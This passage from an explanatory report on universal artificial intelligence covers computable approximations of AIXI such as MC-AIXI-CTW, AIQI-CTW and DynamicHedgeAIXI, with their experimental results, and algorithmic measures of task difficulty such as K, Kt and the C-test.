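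A maximum depth of 1 leaves only two trees, each with a weight of 1/2. Tree A ignores the past, and tree B looks at the previous bit. Suppose the history starts with 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0. Tree A gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. Tree B keeps separate records for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1, and each record gives its two bits a probability of 3/8. Their product is 9/64, or 18/128, so tree B now has 6/7 of the total weight. For the next bit, tree A gives 1 a probability of 1/2 and tree B gives it 5/6. The weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79, so after four bits the agent already favors the bit that continues the alternation.

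Actions are part of the context, but the trees don't predict them. Veness and colleagues also gave each bit of the percept its own set of trees, to keep the records for reward bits separate from those for observation bits.

The user chooses the maximum depth, and the number of cycles it covers depends on how many bits each cycle takes. In a small maze with 4 bits per cycle, a depth of 96 covers the last 24 cycles. In a version of the video game Pac-Man with 26 bits per cycle, the same depth covers fewer than four. Earlier events can affect the predictions only through the counts.

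### Random simulations in place of expectimax

Exact planning would be too slow even with this model. With four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 cycles, there are 8^12 possible futures, or about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in computer Go, to examine a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Each simulation has four stages:

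1. Start from the present and move through the futures already in the search tree. Choose actions by the rule below, and draw each percept at random from the model's predictions.
2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions until the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages for all the situations and actions along the path.

The rule for choosing actions within the tree has to favour good actions but also test neglected ones. It picks the action with the highest value of

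average reward + C × √(ln T / n)

The average ranges from 0 to 1, T is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant the user chooses. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a situation 100 times. It has tried L 80 times with an average of 0.6, and R 20 times with an average of 0.5. L scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and R scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation tries R.

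The estimates converge to the expectimax values for the agent's model as the number of simulations grows. The search can stop at any time and return the action that looks best so far.

The simulated percepts update the context trees, and the agent undoes these changes afterwards. An action that would provide useful information therefore gets a higher value, as it does in AIXI, but only if the benefit arrives before the horizon. Horizons in the tests were 2 to 12 cycles, so Veness and colleagues added random exploration. The probability of a random action started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and shrank by a constant factor each cycle. In the cheese maze, one of the test tasks, it was still about 0.37 after 10,000 cycles.

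A context tree can represent world q3, because the previous reward and the current action determine the next reward. But the agent starts with nearly random actions, so it would press R in the first cycle with a probability of almost 1/2, which would be disastrous. It therefore lacks AIXI's ability to avoid a trap by calculation.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn with exploration, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources the agent needed for near-optimal play on eight small tasks. The last column shows the reward with a simpler planner that used the same model and number of simulations but built no search tree and chose every action after the first at random.

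| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | -0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
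| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10 and opening the wrong one gives -100. Listening gives -1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening a door is worth 0.85 × 10 - 0.15 × 100 = -6.5 on average. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, that answer is right with a probability of about 97%, and opening the door is worth about 6.7 on average. A good policy therefore has to listen at least twice before it opens a door.

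Extended Tiger raises the prize to 30 and adds a chair. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing, so it has to listen, stand up and then open the door. The simpler planner rarely simulates the right sequence by chance. Its average reward of -0.97 is about what it would get by listening forever.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best response is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to play paper after each loss, which always wins. Wins and losses against the random moves cancel out on average, and one round in four is a certain win, so the average reward is 0.25. The agent reached this average, so it had learned to accept losses that let it win the next round.

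In Kuhn poker, the agent played an opponent that followed an optimal strategy. The best possible average reward against it is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent took five million cycles to reach that average, which is a lot of experience for a game with only three cards.

The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score rose with experience and the number of simulations.

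Veness and colleagues also tested two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task that allowed a comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and U-Tree took so long to revise its model that it couldn't run for as many cycles.

### Richer classes of models

A context tree is poorly suited to using information from far back in the history. If the reward depends on what happened 100 cycles ago and each cycle takes 4 bits, the tree must be about 400 levels deep and needs an enormous amount of experience. Veness and colleagues gave images and sound as examples of data their agent couldn't realistically handle.

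*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the most recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history. One question could be whether the agent received a reward exactly 100 cycles ago, so a single branch of the tree replaces hundreds. The user writes the questions in a formal logic and can use them to give the agent background knowledge.

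There may be far too many possible questions, so the agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, first selects the ones that help to predict rewards. It draws random subsets of the questions, builds a decision diagram from each subset and removes the questions that make no difference to the diagram's answers. It keeps the questions that survive in a large enough share of the subsets in which they appear. Each reward has its own threshold, because a single threshold might drop a question that predicts a rare but important reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts, where information about the network's structure is useful, not just the latest few observations.

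The agent selects its questions at the start and can't add new ones later. If they leave out something important, more experience won't correct the error. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a human operator add models while the agent is running. Its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights each model by how well it has predicted rewards, and can drop old models when it runs out of room.

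A new model has no record, so DynamicHedgeAIXI weights it as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent's own mixture. Suppose the agent's only model gave each of the last ten rewards a probability of 1/2, so its weight fell from 1 to 1/1,024. A new model with a weight of 1 would dominate immediately without having predicted anything. It enters with a weight of 1/1,024 instead, so the two models have equal shares. If the new model then gives each actual reward a probability of 0.9 while the old one stays at 0.5, the new model's share reaches 95% after five cycles.

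The agent compares actions by averaging their values across the models. It calculates each model's values using that model's own policy, as if the model were certain to be correct. This takes less computation than planning in the mixture, but the average doesn't include the benefit of actions that would help the agent learn which model is right. Each of the two papers describes its agent as the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. "Richest" refers to the range of worlds the agents can represent, not to their performance on any particular task.

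### Networks that learn the average

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the universal mixture. The network is trained to predict the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next. *From AGI to ASI* credits Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) with showing that, in principle, this training could bring the network all the way to Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

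This penalty is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. With the four-program machine from the first section, a sufficiently large and well-trained network would learn that half of the outputs that begin with 01 continue with 0, a quarter continue with 1 and a quarter stop. Solomonoff's method finds the same proportions by eliminating programs. The averaging takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, during training, and each later prediction takes comparatively little. Programs that run for too long have to be cut off, so the network can learn only a time-limited version of the prior.

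*From AGI to ASI* suggests that training language models on internet text is a similar process with limited resources. To get an agent, one would add explicit planning to the predictor, as AIXI does. The report leaves open how far today's agent software does this, and how far models learn to plan implicitly through reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and compares it with thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. The comparison with language models seems to help explain why prediction can lead to general abilities. But internet text is not a sample of the outputs of random programs, so Solomonoff's guarantees don't apply to the models.

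### Testing AIQI

AIQI, the agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the world, also has a computable version. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict the total reward that will follow each action. AIQI-CTW doesn't simulate futures, so it chooses actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW.

Kim and Lee compared the two agents on rock-paper-scissors with the biased opponent, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, repeating each experiment eight times. Both agents used the same tree depths and looked equally far ahead. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. AIQI-CTW performed better in all three tasks when given the same running time.

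The experiment severely limited MC-AIXI-CTW. It had 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors, where Veness and colleagues needed 5,000 for near-optimal play, and 40 in the grid, where they needed 500. In poker it had 10,000 cycles instead of five million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment shows that AIQI-CTW is the better choice when computing time is short, but not that it would play better given enough computation.

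### How to judge an approximation

The class of environments an agent can represent limits what it can learn. Veness and colleagues adapt a theorem of Hutter's that gives a practical test of whether the class is adequate. If the mixture contains an exact model of the environment with a starting weight of w, the agent's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most ln(1/w) over its lifetime. For a weight of 2^-20, the limit is about 14. Context trees also learn their probabilities from counts, so their total error can keep growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the agent's age. If an agent's errors continue at a steady rate, its class contains no good model, and more experience of the same kind won't help.

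The horizon limits what the agent will deliberately try. In the earlier example, where L always gave 1/2 and R was a gamble, trying R was worthwhile only with more than four cycles left. MC-AIXI-CTW looked four cycles ahead in Pac-Man and two in Kuhn poker. With horizons that short, it would never choose R on purpose, however long it ran, and would depend on random exploration to discover a better option.

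Each approximation also keeps only part of AIXI's theory. MC-AIXI-CTW's average error in estimating the value of any fixed policy goes to zero if the environment depends on a limited number of recent percepts and its rules don't change. To show that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, Veness and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, and they concede that their argument isn't completely rigorous. DynamicHedgeAIXI's guarantee compares it only with the best models available at each time, so the guarantee is weak if the operator supplies poor ones. AIQI's theorem requires the gap between the returns it learns from to be longer than its horizon, but Kim and Lee made the two equal in their experiments because they had introduced the extra length only for the proof. The theorem also requires a correct predictor of the agent's own returns, which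 context trees aren't guaranteed to provide.

The experiments with MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW don't show how these agents compare with ordinary reinforcement learning given equal computing time, which is the most practical comparison. Veness and colleagues gave the competing agents equal experience but not equal computing time, and they note that their own agent needs more computation per cycle on small tasks. The AIQ test has the same limitation, since MC-AIXI ran much more slowly than the other agents. Kim and Lee measured running time, but compared it only with that of MC-AIXI-CTW.

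A fair test would give each agent the same total budget for learning, planning and tuning, and report reward against both computing time and cycles of experience, because the two measures can favour different agents. Simple Q-learning updates one number per cycle, so in a fast simulator it could run millions of cycles in the 10.6 seconds that MC-AIXI-CTW spends on a single action in Tiger. On a physical robot, where each cycle takes real time and may cause damage, an agent that computes for ten seconds per action and learns from fewer trials could be the better choice.

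## How to measure the difficulty of a task

A task's difficulty can't be measured in practice by how long AIXI would take to master it, because nobody can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls it a formal definition rather than an algorithm. Even as a thought experiment, this measure gives strange results, because it counts only the cycles AIXI spends interacting with its environment and not its computation.

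### Why codebreaking is easy for AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this with RSA, a widely used cipher. The recipient of a message chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, n. Anyone can encrypt a message with n, but decrypting it requires the two primes.

If the primes are 3 and 11, n is 33. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and takes the remainder again, which gives 4. The exponent 7 is easy to work out from the primes. An eavesdropper who knows only n can look for the primes by dividing n by 2, then by 3, and succeeds on the second attempt.

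Real keys often have 2,048 bits, and their primes have about 1,024 bits each. The eavesdropper's method then takes roughly 10^308 divisions, but the program for it doesn't get any longer. AIXI needs only a few examples to learn a rule this short, and the divisions don't add to the number of cycles it needs. The large key is therefore as easy to break as the small one when difficulty is measured in cycles.

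Hutter regards this separation of learning from computing as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. Because of it, the number of cycles AIXI takes measures only how much an agent has to find out from its environment. A lock with 10,000 equally likely codes takes AIXI about 5,000 attempts on average, because it can find the code only by trying. Proving a theorem requires nothing from the environment if the agent can check proofs itself, so the difficulty of such tasks is entirely computing time. As Achille and Soatto point out, an agent could go through all possible proofs without ever studying mathematics.

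Hernández-Orallo, who adapted Levin search to tasks that involve chance, measures difficulty by the effort required to find an acceptable policy. The simplest version uses only the policy's length. Later versions add its running time and the number of trials needed to check it.

### The shortest acceptable policy

The first measure, K, is the length in bits of the shortest acceptable policy, meaning the shortest one whose expected score is within the tolerance ε of a perfect 1:

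K(task) = min length(π), over all acceptable policies π

The difficulty of a task can be measured as the length of the shortest program that solves it. This is Kolmogorov complexity, with programs that solve a task in place of programs that print a string. A task that gives full marks whatever the agent does has the lowest possible difficulty. If every policy fails, the difficulty is infinite.

Two worlds from the earlier example show how K differs from the complexity of the environment. Their programs, q1 and q3, have 2 and 4 bits. Let the score be the total reward divided by 3, with no tolerance. "Always L" gets the full score in both worlds, so the two tasks have the same difficulty even though q3 is twice as long as q1. Hernández-Orallo treats the complexity of an environment as a rough upper bound on K, since a very complex environment can have a very simple acceptable policy.

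K also limits what an agent can do. An agent whose program has 80 bits must fail every task with a difficulty above 80, because any task it solved would have a difficulty of 80 or less. Hernández-Orallo uses this to score agents by plotting an agent's success rate against difficulty and taking the area under the curve. The area is finite because the success rate is zero at difficulties above the length of the agent's program. Every level of difficulty can therefore count equally, whereas the Legg-Hutter score gives simple environments most of the weight. The curve can also distinguish two agents with the same area, such as one that is reliable on easy tasks and one that does better on hard ones.

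K stops distinguishing between tasks if the agent has unlimited trials and can remember earlier ones. The program find-L-best, which tries every policy and then keeps using the best, eventually becomes acceptable in any task where some policy is good enough and failed trials do no lasting harm. K is therefore at most the length of find-L-best for all such tasks. If find-L-best is 300 bits long, translating English into Spanish has a difficulty of at most 300, even if every program that can translate straight away is millions of bits long.

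Hernández-Orallo considers 14 example tasks and expects find-L-best to be the shortest policy for four of them: choosing the panel with fewer dots, solving the pattern puzzles of an IQ test, playing Pac-Man and translating. All four would have exactly the same difficulty, although dolphins can do the first and only people and machines can translate. This doesn't affect tasks with even shorter policies, such as the many mazes one can get through by always following the right-hand wall.

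Allowing only one trial removes the ceiling, because a policy can no longer search across trials. But K still ignores computing time, just as AIXI does. The shortest program for addition may count upwards one step at a time, and the shortest sudoku solver tries every possibility. For the same reason, breaking RSA has a low K however large the key is.

### Adding the running time

The second measure, Kt, adds the binary logarithm of the number of steps the policy takes per trial:

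Kt(task) = min [length(π) + log₂ steps(π)], over all acceptable policies π

The sum of a policy's length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes sets the limit on the time of a Levin search, and each extra bit doubles that limit. For example, a policy of 10 bits that takes 200 steps gives 10 + log₂ 200 ≈ 17.6.

Under Kt, large RSA keys are harder to break than small ones. Finding a prime of 1,024 bits by trial division takes about 2^1024 steps, which adds about 1,024 to the difficulty. If every message uses the same key, a policy could contain the prime, which would make the policy about 1,024 bits longer but remove the search. Adding one bit to the program raises Kt as much as doubling the running time does. A better factoring method therefore makes the task easier if it halves the running time more times than the number of bits it adds to the program.

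Hernández-Orallo counts only the steps in which a policy is computing, so in the reaction-time test, the time a policy sleeps between checks for the signal doesn't count. Checking a million times a second instead of ten can take up to 100,000 times as many steps, which adds at most 17 bits.

Unlimited trials cause the same problem for Kt as for K. The program find-LS-best searches for a policy that is efficient as well as good. Suppose its search takes 10^12 steps, after which it uses a policy that takes 200 steps per trial. Over a million trials, the average is about a million steps per trial. Over 10^12 trials, the average is 201, because the search adds only one step per trial. A million-bit translator again adds only its running time to the difficulty, because the length of find-LS-best is counted instead of the translator's.

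Limiting the number of trials eases the problem. In the earlier example, a search that failed for a million trials and then scored 0.9 needed nine million trials to reach an average of 0.8. With a limit of one million trials, its average is 0, so it isn't acceptable. With a moderate limit, a quick search can still be acceptable, but its steps now count.

The limit affects the result, however. In the earlier task of producing the same random text of 1,000 bits in every trial, the policy "copy the text from the previous trial" fails only in the first trial, so its average score over n trials is (n - 1)/n. If an acceptable score is 0.9, this policy is good enough with ten or more trials, and the task is easy. With nine trials, the agent needs a program that contains most of the text, so the difficulty is in the hundreds of bits.

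### Tests with letter series

Hernández-Orallo had already used a version of Kt in the 1990s to build the C-test, the first working intelligence test based on algorithmic information theory. Test takers see the beginning of a series of letters and have to give the next one. The series aaaaaaa is easy to continue. In aacaeag, every second letter is an a and the others skip one letter of the alphabet each time, so the next letter is a. This series takes a longer program to generate, so its difficulty is higher.

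The test had several series at each level of difficulty, and a person's score at each level was the share they answered correctly. In preliminary experiments, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and hardly anyone succeeded at level 8. Their results also correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. These results are good evidence for Kt because the difficulties were calculated rather than based on people's earlier results.

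The evidence is limited to one kind of task, in which the same program describes both the problem and its solution. Anyone who finds the program that generates a series can use it to continue the series. In most interactive tasks, such as chess, the program that describes the environment differs from the program that acts well in it. Hernández-Orallo therefore considers the natural generalization of the C-test to be a measure based on policies, rather than the Legg-Hutter score, which is based on environments.

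A good result on letter series doesn't necessarily show general ability. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program that could pass IQ tests and used a few built-in rules for common patterns to complete series. If enough of the series in a test follow those patterns, such a program is an acceptable policy, and the test is easier than its hardest questions.

### Adding the cost of checking

The third measure accounts for tasks that involve chance, where a policy needs repeated trials to show that it is good. It adds the logarithm of the number of trials:

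difficulty = min [length(π) + log₂ steps(π) + log₂ trials(π)]

The number of trials is z²σ²/margin², as given in the section on policy enumeration, where the margin is the distance between the policy's mean score and the threshold. For example, a 10-bit policy might use 200 steps per trial and have a mean score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. At 95% confidence, it needs about 61 trials to pass a threshold of 0.7 and about 6,147 to pass one of 0.79.

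| What the measure counts | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 | 10 |
| Length and steps | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Length, steps and trials | 23.6 | 30.2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.79 makes the margin ten times smaller and the number of trials 100 times larger, which adds 6.6 bits. K and Kt don't change, because the policy is acceptable at both thresholds.

These figures are upper bounds on the difficulty of the task, since there may be a better policy. Suppose another policy is 14 bits long, takes the same 200 steps, and scores 0.9 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.7 it gives 24.8 bits, so the first policy is still better. At 0.79 it gives 26.5, which lowers the upper bound by almost 4 bits. The longer policy is easier to find than the first at this higher threshold because its average score is more clearly above it.

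The third measure can exaggerate difficulty. Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that gives a reward of 0 or 0.6 at random, whatever the agent does. Every policy has a mean reward of 0.3, so every policy is acceptable at a threshold of 0.29999999. But because the margin is so small, the formula requires about 3 × 10^15 trials, which adds 52 bits to the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo replies that a searcher doesn't know that all policies are equal, so it still has to check. That describes the search fairly, but few people would call the task hard.

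### Counting dots without counting

The task with two panels of dots shows how much the threshold matters. In Hernández-Orallo's version, each panel is a 4 × 4 grid with 1 to 16 dots, ranging in diameter from a fifth of a cell to a whole cell.

A program that recognizes and counts the dots can solve the task perfectly. In Hernández-Orallo's tests, the policy that samples random points instead of counting scored 0.8675 with 100 points per panel, 0.8495 with 50, 0.746 with 10 and 0.575 with one, still better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

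The table compares these versions, assuming that their programs are equally long and that each point takes one step. It shows how many bits the steps and trials add to the length of the program. A dash means that the policy isn't acceptable.

| Threshold | 1 point | 10 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.70 | – | 12.7 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.80 | – | – | 14.3 | 14.2 |
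| 0.86 | – | – | – | 20.6 |

The best number of points rises with the threshold. A single point is never the best choice, even at 0.55, because its results are so close to the threshold that it needs about 1,500 trials. From the first row to the last, the lowest figure rises by 12 bits, or about 4,000 times as much search. At a threshold of 0.95, none of the four versions is acceptable, and the agent may have to learn to count.

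We can't say how hard it is to compare two panels of dots until we set an accuracy threshold. Many animal studies use 80% by convention. An animal that reaches 80% might be counting, or it might be doing something like sampling 50 points.

The threshold matters even more when a test combines several tasks. Suppose half the trials come from an easy task and half from a hard one, and the agent needs an average of 0.6 to pass. It can pass by scoring 0.8 on the easy task and only 0.4 on the hard one, so the difficulty of the combined test is mostly that of the easy task. Hernández-Orallo suggests setting a separate threshold for each task so that their difficulties are comparable.

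### The difficulty of a single question

The measures so far apply to a whole task, such as division, not to a single question, such as 1252/626. If a task consisted only of this question, the best policy would be "answer 2". The same policy would solve a task consisting only of 6/3, so the two questions would be equally easy.

Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of a question relative to the task it comes from. One starts with a very low threshold for the task and finds the policy that meets it with the least effort. As the threshold rises, policies that take more effort replace that one. The difficulty of the question is the effort of the first of these policies that handles the question well. The policy "Answer 2" doesn't count unless it is the best policy for the whole task at some threshold.

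In the dots task, the best policy at the lowest thresholds is "always choose left", which is right half the time. At higher thresholds the best policy is to sample points, and at the highest it is to count the dots. A policy that samples a few points can easily compare a panel of 2 dots with one of 15. Comparing 7 large dots with 8 small ones may require counting, so that question is harder.

The definition rates unusual questions as difficult. If a question needs a special rule that helps with nothing else, a policy will include that rule only when the threshold is close to perfect. The definition assigns no difficulty to a question that none of the best policies handles. Hernández-Orallo offers it as a starting point and doesn't claim that it matches intuition in every case.

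### The reference machine and undiscovered shortcuts

All these measures include the length of a program, which a change of reference machine can shift by a constant number of bits. A shift of 10 bits matters little for a task with a difficulty of 500 bits, but if two tasks differ by only 5 bits, it makes that difference meaningless.

Relying on a single best policy makes the result more fragile than it has to be. Hernández-Orallo also gives a version of K that adds up all acceptable policies:

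difficulty = -1/2 × log₂ Σ(π) 2^(-2 × length(π))

If the only acceptable policy has 20 bits, this measure gives 20, as before. If there are 1,024 acceptable policies of 20 bits, it gives 15. A task with many solutions therefore counts as easier than a task with one, which seems right, and no single program determines the result.

A more serious weakness is that one has to solve a task before one can measure its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls finding the best policy the hardest part of the estimate. Any acceptable policy gives an upper bound on the difficulty, but to show that this bound is exact, one has to rule out every policy that would give a lower value. Even at a billion steps per second, this takes decades for a difficulty of 60. K is worse still, because no program can compute it.

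The designer of a test can reduce this problem. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists put most of their effort into preparing good questions and discard those whose difficulty is doubtful. A long calculation done once, before the test, can save every later subject from thousands of useless questions. The designer can also choose a policy of known length and generate tasks that it solves. This sets an upper bound on the tasks' difficulty, but a shorter policy may solve some of them.

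Blind search can also overstate the difficulty of a task that gives useful feedback. Suppose a task has two parts, each of which needs a policy of 20 bits. If the agent only learns whether the whole attempt succeeded, it has to search about a trillion (2^40) combinations. If it also learns which part went wrong, it can search for the two policies separately, which takes about two million attempts. The measure accounts for this reduction only if the candidate policies include ones that can do such a search themselves.

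Search is also only one way to acquire a policy. Someone who has a 40-bit policy can pass it on by sending 40 bits, although finding it from scratch could take a trillion attempts. An agent that knows 25 relevant bits from earlier tasks has only 15 left to find. Search effort therefore measures how hard a task is for an agent that starts with no knowledge and has no teacher. This makes the measure independent of any particular population, but unable to predict how a trained person or model will do.

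### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers of AI systems often measure a task's difficulty by the time a person would need to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Human time is a fixed scale for tracking progress that anyone can understand. Unlike a count of search steps, it also shows how much work a system could take over.

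But tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine, evidently because the kind of work matters too. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models.

Human time measures how long it takes to apply a skill, while search effort measures how hard the skill is to acquire. The two can differ in either direction:

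| Task | Time for a practised person | Search effort from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 20-digit numbers | Perhaps half an hour by hand | Low, since a short program does it quickly |
| Translate a page into Spanish | About an hour | Enormous, since the program must contain two languages |
| Break a 2,048-bit RSA key | Hopeless by hand | Up to about 1,000 bits by trial division, nearly all of it running time |

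Measuring a translation task by the hour it takes a translator leaves out the years the translator spent learning Spanish. Search effort includes learning the language, but from scratch. For a language model that has already read a lot of Spanish, the translator's time is probably the better measure of difficulty.

A second approach rates the abilities that a question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others, uses a set of general scales with written rubrics, which language models apply to questions from many benchmarks. The ratings give each benchmark a profile of demands and each model a profile of abilities. A program called an assessor then uses a question's demands to predict whether a model will answer it correctly.

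Search effort is a single number, so it can't distinguish a question that requires obscure knowledge from one that requires a long chain of reasoning. A profile of demands can, which helps explain why a model fails. A profile also takes much less work to produce, because the rater doesn't have to find the best policy. But a rating describes how a question looks to the rater. If the longest answer on an exam is always correct, a rater who doesn't notice this may judge the questions demanding, while a search would soon find the policy "choose the longest answer".

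A third approach draws policies at random and records how well they do. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, calls an environment easy if it has "many simple policies achieving good results", and difficult otherwise. The paper tests the idea in very simple worlds, where an agent lives in a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. It estimates the complexity of each policy by compressing its program and compares this with the reward the policy earns.

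The performance of random policies shows how forgiving a task is. In both q1 and q3, choosing at random in each of the three cycles earns full marks one time in eight. If a total reward of 2 out of 3 is enough, half of the random policies pass in q1, but only a quarter pass in q3, where the first R ends all reward. The average total is 1.5 in q1 and 0.875 in q3. K and Kt don't reflect this difference, because "always L" solves both tasks. They measure the effort of finding the right policy, but not the reward lost to wrong policies along the way.

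We learn very little about the difficulty of a hard task by sampling random policies. If the only good policy has 40 bits, about one draw in a trillion finds it, so a million draws would almost certainly all fail, as they would if the policy had 400 bits. Search effort is a more useful measure for hard tasks, because a single known good policy sets an upper bound on it, however someone found that policy.

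Psychologists also use success rates to measure difficulty, but they test people instead of random programs. In item response theory, a standard method for designing tests, the difficulty of a question is the level of ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the chance of guessing correctly and 100%. For the panels of dots, guessing succeeds half the time, so this is the level at which a subject is right 75% of the time. The method also measures how sharply a question separates weaker subjects from stronger ones, which search effort does not measure. But the result depends on who took the test, and Hernández-Orallo warns that many tasks that are very hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

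VERITAS, a benchmark from *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), may be the closest current equivalent to measuring difficulty by search effort. An easy task might ask an agent to list all of Google's AI models on the website Hugging Face and find the one whose name has a given hash, a code calculated from the name. A hash gives no clue about the name it came from, so the agent has to check the models one by one. Harder tasks combine seven such searches, or require the agent to look up a detail of each item before calculating its hash.

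The benchmark makes tasks harder by enlarging the search space or complicating their structure. It models the chance of success as (T/N)^k, where T is the agent's budget, N is the number of items in the search space and k reflects the task's structure. An agent that can check half the items has a 1/2 chance of success if k is 1, but less than 1% if k is 7. Doubling the number of items doubles the work, which would add one bit to the task's difficulty under Kt.

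VERITAS tests whether an agent can carry out a tedious search without missing anything. Unlike Levin search, it doesn't require the agent to discover an unknown policy. The policy "check every item" is short and obvious, so K would be low even for a very long list. The amount of work each task takes is roughly known, because the hash rules out undiscovered shortcuts, which could make other tasks easier than they seem.
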